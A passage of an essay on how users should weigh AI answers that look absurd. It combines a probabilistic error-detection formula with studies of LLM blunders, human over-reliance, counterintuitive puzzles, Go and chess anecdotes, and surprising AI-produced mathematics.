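People choose which questions to ask an AI system. Someone who can easily split a bill may never ask about one, and may use the system only for subjects like tax law, drug interactions and probability, where correct answers conflict with common sense more often. If half of a user's questions are counterintuitive instead of one in ten, the average false-alarm rate rises to about 15%, and the chance that an absurd-looking answer is wrong drops from 48% to about 17%.

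Systems may also make more mistakes on hard questions, which makes an absurd-looking answer more likely to be wrong, but it may still be more likely to be right. Suppose the system gets one counterintuitive question in five wrong, four times the earlier error rate. If the user still finds 60% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones absurd, an absurd-looking answer is wrong only one time in three. The higher error rate raises this chance less than one might expect, because the user is also less able to tell which answers are wrong.

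When the system is wrong, the user can be wrong too. If the user is right in 40% of the cases where the system is wrong, as in the earlier example of 100 questions, then an 86% chance that the system is wrong, as in the first row of the table, gives only about a 35% chance that the user is right. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because if one answer is wrong the other must be right. When many answers are possible, the user may have no alternative to offer. A patient can find 400 pills a day absurd without having any idea what the correct dose is.

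For this reason, a more general version of the rule, which Elga gives in a footnote, suits absurd answers better. It sets how probable the disputed claim itself should be, given the circumstances, without reference to which of the two people is right. A user can apply it to "each share is $280" without first settling on $28.

### What the formula leaves out

Absurdity comes in degrees, as Grundmann notes, but the formula treats an answer as either absurd or not. Suppose that of the 60% of wrong answers that look absurd, a third look wildly absurd and the rest mildly so, while only one right answer in 10,000 looks wildly absurd. The 86% chance that an absurd-looking answer is wrong then becomes 99% for wildly absurd answers and 81% for the others. A share of $450 on a bill of $215 is presumably wildly absurd.

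The formula also ignores the system's reaction to the user's answer, which mattered in Elga's case of two people who each found the other's answer insane. The user can treat this reaction as a second detector with its own rates. Suppose the user tells the system their answer, and the system calls such an answer impossible half the time when the system is right but only a tenth of the time when it is wrong. If it calls the answer impossible this time, the user should divide the odds that the system is wrong by five, which lowers the chance that it is wrong from 86% to about 56%. If the system calls every rival answer impossible, the odds don't change.

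The error rate is uncertain too. Elga says that even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because you shouldn't be certain that you can recognise good advisers. Suppose a user is 90% sure that a system errs 0.5% of the time but thinks there is a 10% chance that it errs 5% of the time. On average, the user expects it to be wrong on 0.95% of questions. With the first hit and false-alarm rates, the chance that an absurd-looking answer is wrong is then about 54%, rather than 38%. Such an answer also raises the chance that this is the worse system from 10% to about 33%. This is a milder form of Elga's conclusion that a forecaster who expects eggplants is crazy.

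For some questions, a user may be unable to supply the numbers. Elga thinks that if a friend denies that 1+1=2, there may be no fact about how reliable you would consider the two of you after setting aside your own view of the sum, because that view is too closely connected to the rest of your reasoning. He compares setting it aside to asking what you think of Jennifer Lopez apart from your belief that the Earth exists. If an AI system said that 1+1=3, a user could hardly work out their false-alarm rate without using the arithmetic in dispute.

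Two people can also find an answer equally absurd for very different reasons. One diner has noticed that $450 is more than the whole bill, while another just feels that it can't be right. The formula gives both the same result unless someone has measured their reactions separately, which seems odd. People often treat other people's beliefs as readings that indicate the facts more or less reliably. *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012) focuses on whether they should view their own beliefs the same way, as a third party would, which is less clear.

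### Where the numbers should come from

On the view that well-founded confidence is enough, the user can estimate the numbers using everything they know, including their own reasoning about the answer. Kelly would have the diner consider the evidence behind his reaction, not just the fact that he had it. The diner can see that $450 is more than the total. This would almost never happen if $450 were correct, so he can put his false-alarm rate in this case close to zero. Lackey would let him lower it a little further because he knows he is sober and has read the bill carefully.

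This is reasonable for the bill but risky as a general method. The user with the log scored every absurd-looking answer as the system's error, so they would record a false-alarm rate of zero. If they then applied the formula, they would be certain that every such answer is wrong.

Independence requires figures that don't depend on the user's reasoning about the disputed answer. The user may consider how often people misjudge which of two printed numbers is larger, just as Christensen lets the diner in Careful Checking consider how reliable his method is.

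A reliable method gives the user no advantage over a source that also used it, as in Christensen's case of the two people who can "see" whether a number is prime. Suppose an AI system compares every share of the bill with the total before it answers. It will already have caught most of the mistakes the user could catch by making the same comparison. Few of its remaining mistakes will look absurd, so the user's hit rate in the formula is low. The false-alarm rate hasn't changed, because the user is as likely as ever to misread the bill.

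Grundmann's example of Fred and the red lamp fits the formula, even though preemption forbids users to weigh their own reasons from the expert's field and so seems to rule the formula out. Fred is no more likely to see red if his colleague is wrong about the lamp than if his colleague is right. The ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate is therefore at most one, so seeing red is not evidence against what the colleague said.

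Grundmann suggests that, under normal conditions, impressions of absurdity may reliably pick out badly irrational claims. But he thinks they become an anti-expert bias when the claim comes from an expert, because experts often say things that are new, hard to take in and contrary to what laypeople believe. In terms of the formula, laypeople have a high false-alarm rate when judging experts' claims, though presumably not when checking restaurant bills.

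Suppose careful tests showed that users find 60% of a system's wrong sums absurd but only 0.5% of its right ones. A user who finds a sum absurd could then cite the tests as a reason to doubt it. This reason seems to be domain-independent, because the tests are evidence about people's reactions and not about arithmetic. Grundmann might reply that the impression still comes from the user's own ideas about arithmetic, which no longer count once the system has given its verdict. That is a good reply to someone who argues that the sum must be wrong because it looks wrong, but it is less convincing against someone who treats the impression as a reading from an instrument that other people have tested, since an instrument can be accurate even if it works by a bad theory.

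## What absurd mistakes AI systems make, and whether users notice

The formula requires real error rates and hit rates, which are hard to get, partly because AI systems often fail where people least expect it. A system may solve a research problem in mathematics and then miss a question that a child could answer. Researchers call this uneven ability a jagged frontier. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that people who have watched a system do one task often can't predict how it will do on another.

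There is no strong reason to expect the same questions to be hard for people and language models. People struggle when a question takes years of training or more steps than they can keep in their heads. A model's chances depend more on whether the question resembles something in its training text, and on whether a detail in the wording suggests the wrong kind of answer. The form of the input also matters, because a language model receives text in chunks that are often several letters long. It has to have learned how a word is spelled, while a child can look at the letters.

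### Strawberries, decimals and puzzles made easy

In 2023 and 2024, chatbots' best-known absurd mistakes were miscounting the r's in "strawberry" and claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Current leading models get both questions right. By August 2025, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) was already describing the strawberry mistake as something from the recent past.

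A correct answer to a famous question, though, is weak evidence of a general ability. Malek and colleagues asked models to count how often one letter occurs in a short paragraph, which is tedious but no harder in principle than counting the r's in "strawberry". OpenAI's o1 got every question right. Even with five attempts at each question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 30%, GPT-4o 15% and DeepSeek R1 5%.

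The researchers also changed a few characters in each of 97 well-known puzzles so that the answer became obvious. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some ingenuity. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each purple one can meet a yellow one, leaving them all maroon. Models that were good at the original puzzles did badly on the easy versions, often because they reused steps from the hard solution. Every model did better when the easy puzzle was about football fans and no longer resembled the famous one.

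### The car wash question

In early 2026, people began sharing a new question of this kind. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a Mastodon user who wanted to wash his car and asked four chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four told him to walk, even though he needed to bring the car.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model ten times whether to walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away. Only five answered "drive" every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 did so seven times, and 33 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, never did. The usual reason given for walking was that it saves fuel over such a short distance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that you might need to drive the car into an automatic wash, but still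 recommended walking. In a trial run, Perplexity's Sonar correctly answered "drive", but argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them takes energy. In the next ten runs, it gave the same argument and concluded "walk".

A second study, *The Model Says Walk* (2026), looked for the cause by changing parts of the question. Hiding the distance moved all seven models it covers towards driving, while changing the goal had smaller and less consistent effects. As the distance grew, the models shifted from walking to driving in much the same pattern as they did for a trip to a coffee shop. One of the seven, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred the correct option on 16 of 18 prompts about the car wash and two similar errands, but answered "drive" only once in ten runs of Wunderlich's test. A model's score on a question like this can therefore depend heavily on the set-up.

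Wunderlich also put the car wash question to 10,000 people, and only 71.5% chose "drive". Some of the others may have pressed a button without thinking. But people who would say "walk" themselves are unlikely to find that answer absurd from a chatbot, so the hit rate may be well below 100% even for this famous blunder. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 142 people averaged 71% on questions about everyday cause and effect, and their errors were broadly similar to those of 46 language models.

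*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 questions built on the same principle. In each, someone asks for help with a plan that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The question also includes numbers that could prompt the model to calculate. A model avoids the trap if it identifies the problem and doesn't supply a plan.

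| Model | Avoided the trap | Recognised the problem but went along with the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 22.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 18.0% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% |
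| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.1% | 27.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% |

These scores aren't error rates for everyday use, so they don't belong in the formula as such. Wu and colleagues rewrote questions that were too easy for a strong model and kept the ones it got wrong. The two best models also date from April 2026. The scores do show that one famous question proves little. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed the car wash question in Wunderlich's test, but it got more than half of these trick questions wrong.

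The last column matters to users because those answers include an objection that the recommendation doesn't reflect. Someone who reads the whole answer may notice it.

The models usually had the relevant knowledge. Wu and colleagues returned to the cases in which four models had recognised the problem but complied anyway, and asked them about the fact alone, without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the answers were correct. This supports opening a new conversation and asking whether one person's equal share can ever exceed the bill. Asking a different model may help less, because the weaker open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, tended to fail on the same questions. Claude Opus 4.7's failures overlapped least with those of the other models.

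### What longer reasoning fixes

Many models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but how much this reduces absurd mistakes varies a great deal. In Wunderlich's test, the version of Grok 4.1 without such reasoning never gave the correct answer, "drive", while the reasoning version gave it in eight of ten runs. Kimi K2 improved only from zero to two out of ten, and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro scored zero where Sonar Pro had scored four. Ten runs is a small sample, and these comparisons are between different products, not one model given more or less time.

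Longer reasoning can even lower accuracy. When Malek and colleagues had models count three words in a longer paragraph, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 65% and its "thinking" version scored 5%.

The results are better on small logic problems. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) tests models on whether a few linked points can each get a colour so that no two linked points match. On the simplest set, most of the newer reasoning models made no mistakes. On harder ones, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting made no errors in the mathematical version and two in 2,500 trials in a version about friends. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 20% of the solvable problems about friends wrong. Most models' errors consisted of calling a solvable problem impossible.

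The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter at least as much as its length. Wu and colleagues tried three instructions on two models, and all three helped. The most effective was to check first whether the task was feasible. The least effective was to give an explicit verdict on feasibility before anything else, perhaps because the models wrote a perfunctory verdict and then didn't use it.

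A good instruction can also stop working when it is part of a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 trials when given only a short instruction to reason in a set structure. When the same instruction was part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in their products, the model was right in six of 20 trials with one such prompt and in none of 20 with another. Users may therefore get a sensible answer in one app and an absurd one in another that runs the same model, and they rarely see either app's prompt.

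### Looking for a safe range of easy questions

Users could tolerate uneven ability if there were a range of easy questions on which a system never failed. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for such a range in 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. Their questions covered addition, anagrams, the location and size of cities, science, and practical tasks such as rearranging a timetable. They rated each question's difficulty by how many people out of 100 they would expect to get it wrong, based on a study of human expectations. They also phrased each kind of question in 15 different ways.

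Larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, gave more correct answers. But GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear improvement on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% even on the easiest questions. Only GPT-4's answers to easy science questions looked nearly safe from error. The wording of a question could also matter. Zhou and colleagues describe a user who gets a wrong answer to "Add 3913 and 92" and a right one to "3913 + 92 =".

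Early models often avoided a question or produced something that wasn't an answer, which made the failure obvious. Later ones were much more likely to give a wrong answer that looked sensible. In a second human study, people judged whether the models' answers were correct, and they often overlooked errors on difficult questions. Zhou and colleagues found no range of questions easy enough that either the models made no errors or people could spot them. In AlphaGalileo's press release about the work, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert concludes that supervision by users isn't the solution.

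In a later document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These anecdotes can't show how common the failures were. Wu and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because the models that reason best in general also avoided the most traps. Greater ability now seems to bring fewer silly mistakes, but a score of 54.8% is still far from a safe range.

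Programs that play the board game Go had a similar weakness long after surpassing the best human players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that beat them by getting them to make blunders an amateur could see, and one of its authors learned to do the same without a computer's help. The developer of KataGo, one of the strongest programs, retrained it against such attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacker still won 56% of its games against the retrained program, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.

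### Wrong answers that look right

Many AI mistakes don't look absurd, so users can't rely on a sense of absurdity to catch them. A diner who glances at the total can see that a $450 share is impossible. But someone who reads that a colouring problem has no solution would have to solve it to know that the answer is wrong, and the wrong answer about the chameleons comes with what looks like a proof.

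The best-known experiments on whether people catch an AI's mistakes used errors that look right. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each problem has a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to give either the correct answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation.

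In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on about half the questions. They followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. People without the chatbot got 45.8% right. Those with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, and they were more confident overall. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes as uncritically accepting an AI's answers instead of reasoning for oneself.

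The 79.8% figure is probably too high as a measure of the chatbot's influence. People working alone got more than half the questions wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer, so many of those who followed the chatbot would have made the mistake without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the chatbot affected only the questions on which people opened it, its wrong answers lowered accuracy on those questions by roughly 25 percentage points.

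In another of the experiments, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and 7.8% of its right answers, compared with 12.4%. They were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not simply more suspicious. Their ratio of justified to unjustified rejections, which corresponds to the ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate in the formula, was about 5.4, compared with 1.6 in the control group. That is still far too low for a reliable system. At that ratio, if a system erred 5% of the time, only about 22% of the answers people rejected would be wrong.

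Shaw and Nave combined money with feedback, so their results can't show which of the two helped. Other experiments suggest that feedback matters a lot. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed questions about science, logic and probability with a chatbot for up to five minutes per question. One version of the chatbot argued for the wrong answer on each of the first four questions. On the fifth, it persuaded 48% of the time if people hadn't been told the correct answers to the earlier questions, but only 21% if they had. Without feedback, a chatbot that had been right on all four questions was no more persuasive than one that had been wrong on all four.

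The questions in this study were hard. Students in a preliminary test got 47% right, when guessing between the two options would have given them 50%, so they had little basis for finding either option absurd. Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth made a chatbot more persuasive only among people who were already very confident of their own answer. Similarly, in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), wrong advice from an AI misled quiz players only 1.7% of the time when they had the right answer to begin with.

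In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that are hard to find in online text, and an AI model that got almost all of them wrong. Any colour is plausible for a uniform, so participants could hardly have noticed the mistakes. Participants could always say that they didn't know. In the first experiment, those without AI did so 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI.

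A later experiment in the series paid people ten cents for each correct answer, deducted ten for each wrong one and reminded them of this before every question. Among people with AI, the share of "don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8%, and the share of correct answers from 11% to 16%. Without AI, people were right about 28% of the time. In another of the experiments, access to AI raised people's average confidence from about 30 points to 76 when no money was at stake. Merely having an answer seems to make people much less willing to suspend judgment, which matters for a user who would like to do so when an answer looks strange.

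Expertise gives limited protection against an AI's mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online crowd workers made judgments about teaching, sometimes with an AI's suggested label beside the question. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the crowd workers 75.5%. Both groups did better on the same questions without a suggestion.

It may help to show users the AI's evidence without its verdict. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two candidate answers helped people when the model was right, but not meaningfully when it was wrong. In fact-checking experiments, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) showed people the evidence an AI assistant had found but not its conclusion. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the hidden conclusion was correct,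 and when it was wrong they did no worse than people without the assistant. Users who read the evidence first can form an opinion before the verdict sways them.

Even when people see a system fail at an easy task, they may not hold it against the system much. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, with one, three or five mistakes. Some people saw mistakes on the simplest diagrams, and others saw them on the most complex. Everyone could then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one mistake to 21 cents after five. But people who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25, a difference that could be due to chance. This reaction may be sensible if ability is as uneven as the car wash results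 suggest, since a system that fails on an easy task may still succeed on a hard one.

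## When the answer that looks absurd is correct

Researchers who study reliance on AI often plant wrong answers and count how many people catch them, which gives something like a hit rate. The formula also needs a false-alarm rate, the share of right answers that look absurd, but that gets much less attention. A few well-known puzzles show how high the false-alarm rate can be.

### The Monty Hall problem

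A game-show contestant faces three closed doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the other two. She picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers to let her switch to door 2. The car now has a 1/3 chance of being behind door 1 and a 2/3 chance of being behind door 2, even though it seems obvious that each of the two remaining doors has a 50% chance.

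Her first pick had a 1/3 chance of being right. Whichever door she picks, at least one of the others hides a goat, and the host can always find it. So when he reveals a goat, she learns nothing about whether her pick was right, and door 1 still has a 1/3 chance. Doors 2 and 3 together had a 2/3 chance, and now that door 3 is open, door 2 alone has that 2/3 chance.

Counting games may be more convincing. Suppose she picks door 1 in 300 games, and the car is behind each door in 100 of them. In the 100 games with the car behind door 2, the host must open door 3. In the 100 with the car behind door 1, he can open either of the other doors, and he opens door 3 in about 50. She therefore sees him open door 3 in about 150 games, and switching wins 100 of them.

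The argument depends on what the host knows. If he has forgotten where the car is and opens door 2 or door 3 at random, he will open door 3 and find a goat in about 100 of the 300 games. The car is behind door 1 in 50 of these and behind door 2 in the other 50, so switching makes no difference. Someone who has memorised "always switch" may find this answer absurd too. A language model could also get it wrong by reusing the famous solution, as models did with the altered puzzles in Malek and colleagues' experiments.

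In studies of the standard version, about 85% of people don't switch. Grundmann cites these studies as evidence that outrageous expert judgments can be true. Expertise doesn't always help. In September 1990 Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist for the American magazine *Parade*, told a reader that switching was better. About 10,000 people wrote to her, nearly 1,000 of them with PhDs, and most said she was wrong. By her count, 65% of the letters from universities were against her answer. Robert Sachs, a mathematician at George Mason University, told her she was wrong. He later admitted his mistake to the *New York Times* and said that, as a penance, he was answering everyone who wrote to reproach him.

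Some critics complained, more fairly, that the printed question omitted the rule that the host had to reveal a goat and offer a switch. By vos Savant's account, though, nearly all her correspondents understood the game as she did and still got it wrong. She asked schools to play it with cups, and the pupils' results persuaded many people whom her arguments hadn't. Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, also refused to believe the answer when his friend Andrew Vázsonyi explained it. He gave in after seeing a computer simulation, but was annoyed that he still didn't understand why switching worked.

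### A rope around the equator

In Grundmann's other puzzle, which takes less time to solve, a rope lies tightly around the equator. Someone adds 12 metres to it and lifts it evenly all the way round. The gap beneath it would be 1.9 metres, enough for most adults to walk under, though people tend to think it would be close to zero.

A circle's circumference is 2π times its radius, so raising the rope by a height *h* all the way round adds 2π*h* to its length. Setting 2π*h* equal to 12 metres gives *h* = 12/6.28, or about 1.9 metres. The Earth's size doesn't affect the result, so adding 12 metres to a rope around a football would produce the same gap.

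People correctly notice that twelve metres is a tiny fraction of the rope's length, then wrongly conclude that the gap must be tiny compared with a person. The gap is the same fraction of the Earth's radius, about three ten-millionths, but the radius is about 6,371 kilometres, so the gap is about 1.9 metres.

A square makes the answer easier to accept. If you move a fence around a square field outwards by one metre on every side, each side gets two metres longer, however large the field is. That takes eight extra metres of fence, so 12 extra metres would move it out by 1.5 metres.

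Accepting the answer of 1.9 metres doesn't correct the intuition, however. If someone instead pulled the rope up at a single point until the same 12 metres of slack was gone, the peak would be about 640 metres above the ground. The rope would leave the surface roughly 90 kilometres away on each side, and over that distance a straight line can climb a long way while being only six metres longer than the curved ground beneath it. The calculation requires some trigonometry, and picturing a square field doesn't simplify it.

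### When a feeling of rightness deserves trust

In both puzzles, a wrong answer comes to mind at once and feels right, so the correct one seems absurd. The psychologist Valerie Thompson and her colleagues measured this feeling in 2011. They asked people for their first answer to a reasoning problem and how right it felt, then gave them as long as they liked to reconsider. When the first answer felt right, people spent less time reconsidering it and were less likely to change it. Answers that came quickly also tended to feel more right. A quick wrong answer can therefore feel right enough that people see no need to check it.

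People who give a wrong intuitive answer may still have slight doubts about it. Wim De Neys and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who fell for the bat-and-ball problem were less confident than people who answered a version without the trap. But they were still quite confident, so the doubt was easy to ignore.

Intuition can also be excellent, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when. Kahneman had spent his career studying the errors of intuition, while Klein had studied firefighters whose snap decisions saved lives. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the person must have had a long time to learn them, with prompt and clear feedback. Nurses and chess players can meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead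 usually can't, however experienced they are. People can feel just as sure when neither condition is met, so Kahneman and Klein did not include confidence as a condition.

They also retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was famous for predicting typhoid. He felt patients' tongues and often announced that they would soon develop the disease. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them, and every new case seemed to confirm his skill. The user who logged each absurd-looking answer as the AI's mistake got the same kind of feedback.

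The diner who rejects a $450 share easily meets both conditions. A part is always smaller than the whole, and everyone has years of practice at comparing prices and finding out about their mistakes from cashiers and bank statements. Few people have similar experience with conditional probability or with ropes 40,000 kilometres long.

Learning can be slow even when the feedback is good. In a 2010 experiment, Walter Herbranson and Julia Schroeder let pigeons play a version of the Monty Hall game for food. After a month, the birds were switching on about 96% of trials. Students were switching only about two thirds of the time after 200 rounds. The game's odds never change and every round gives an immediate result, but sticking wins a third of the time, so a single result shows little about which strategy is better. A user who only occasionally checks an AI's answers has much less to learn from.

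### Move 37 and the Deep Blue bug

Professional Go players satisfy Kahneman and Klein's conditions as well as anyone, at least when they judge human play. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Professionals normally make such a move closer to the edge. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, called AlphaGo's move very strange, and his co-commentator thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would have played the move at about one in 10,000.

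AlphaGo won the game, and the match four games to one. Winning doesn't show that every move was good, but professionals who studied move 37 came to admire it. Their experience had taught them which moves good human players make, but it gave them little guidance about a program that had improved by playing millions of games against itself.

People can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a machine's error to insight. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was losing the first game of its match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, when it moved a rook to a square where it did no good. Kasparov's team reportedly concluded that the computer must have calculated, 20 or more moves ahead, that the natural move would lose. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, later told the writer Nate Silver that a bug had caused the move. The program had failed to choose a move, so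 it played a random one.

Kasparov won that game but resigned the next one in a position that analysts soon showed he could have drawn, and he later lost the match. Some people think the rook move led him to overestimate the computer, though nobody can be sure how much it affected him.

To a spectator, the two moves looked similar because in each case a very strong program had done something no strong player would do. If a program's blunders and its best ideas look equally strange, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are about the same, so strangeness does not change the odds of an error. The engineers could distinguish the moves because they had other evidence. DeepMind's team could see that AlphaGo had rated move 37 highly after searching ahead, while IBM's team could trace the rook move to a fault in the program and fix it.

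A good record doesn't guarantee that an absurd-looking answer is correct either. In the fourth game against Lee, AlphaGo failed to anticipate his brilliant 78th move and then played several moves that looked pointless. They were mistakes, and Lee won, though AlphaGo's earlier play had given spectators reason to wonder whether there was another deep plan behind them. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that the program had gone wrong on move 79 and that its estimate of its chances didn't reflect this until about move 87.

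### Results that mathematicians did not expect

In mathematics, AI systems have recently produced correct answers that contradicted what specialists believed. Some of these concern multiplication. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes about *n*² steps for two numbers with *n* digits each. Murtagh (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* that mathematicians assumed for millennia that nothing was faster, until a 23-year-old student found a better method in 1960. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven later reduced the number of steps to about *n* log *n*. For numbers with a million digits, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. When it announced their algorithm, CNRS, the French national research centre, said the remaining problem was to prove that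 no quicker method exists.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that multiplies integers in slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps. The release covered 372 problems, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, called the day one of the biggest in mathematical history. Harvey (2026), one of the few people who understand the earlier algorithm in full detail, called the new bound "utterly ridiculous" in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*. He wrote that, unlike most of the other startling results in the release, it was not even supposed to be true.

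Harvey took it seriously anyway because of OpenAI's track record. He tried to read the paper but soon gave up, so he asked Claude Fable 5.1, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, to explain it. After two weeks of questions, he understood parts of the argument and thought the result was plausible, although he stressed that he hadn't checked the proof in detail. He also supposed that thousands of other AI instances had examined the paper by then, and that news of a serious mistake would have got out. But those instances were hardly independent of one another. Harvey's own questions were a better test because he could compare at least some of the answers with what he knew about the earlier algorithm.

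Harvey wrote that a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, would greatly increase his confidence if an expert confirmed that it proved the right statement. He knew of no such proof on 20 October. Running the algorithm wouldn't help to check the result, because the gain is too small. The first version improves on *n* log *n* by a factor of log *n* raised to the power 2⁻¹⁸², and even for a number with as many digits as there are atoms in the observable universe, that factor differs from 1 by less than one part in 10⁵⁰. Many commentators found such a small gain laughable, but Harvey thinks it is enormous because it grows far faster with *n* than the gains researchers made between 1971 and the discovery of the *n* log *n* algorithm.

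A related result makes the algorithm look less strange. Fast multiplication relies on the Fourier transform, a calculation that also has a famous *n* log *n* method. In November OpenAI proved that, in the standard theoretical model, the transform needs only about *n* times the square root of log *n* operations. That result does have a Lean proof, and *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that someone outside the company has rebuilt and rechecked it. The transform result doesn't prove the claim about multiplying whole numbers, but it removes one reason to think *n* log *n* was a natural limit.

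Specialists can't avoid such surprises just by expecting every method to get faster. On the same day, OpenAI published a proof, partly checked by computer, that multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices (grids of numbers) takes about *n* to the power 9/4 steps. Experts had long conjectured that the power could be brought down almost to 2, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. They had therefore been too optimistic about multiplying matrices, although they had been too pessimistic about multiplying numbers.

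#### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed in 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to send each point to a new point. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how the map changes volumes near each point. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first, which would mean the first map never sends two different points to the same place.

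On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and Anthropic, announced on social media that the conjecture was false. A friend had asked him during the football World Cup final whether a counterexample existed, and he had passed the question to Claude Fable. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026), in *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么*, printed its answer, a map that sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*P*, *Q*, *R*), where:

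*P* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*Q* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*R* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Readers had good reason to be suspicious, because people had announced disproofs of this conjecture before and others had then found flaws in them, as 李 pointed out at the time in *Fable“证伪”雅可比猜想，一纸公式破解百年数学难题！*. But anyone can check half of the claim with school algebra. The map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. The other half is that the determinant equals −2 everywhere, which can be checked by hand with some calculus or quickly with suitable software. Several people soon confirmed both halves independently.

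The counterexample shows that a surprising answer can be very hard to find and still easy to check. Mathematicians had worked on the conjecture for 87 years, but once the formulas were public, people could check them without trusting Claude, Alpöge or their own sense of what was plausible.

#### When checking takes specialists

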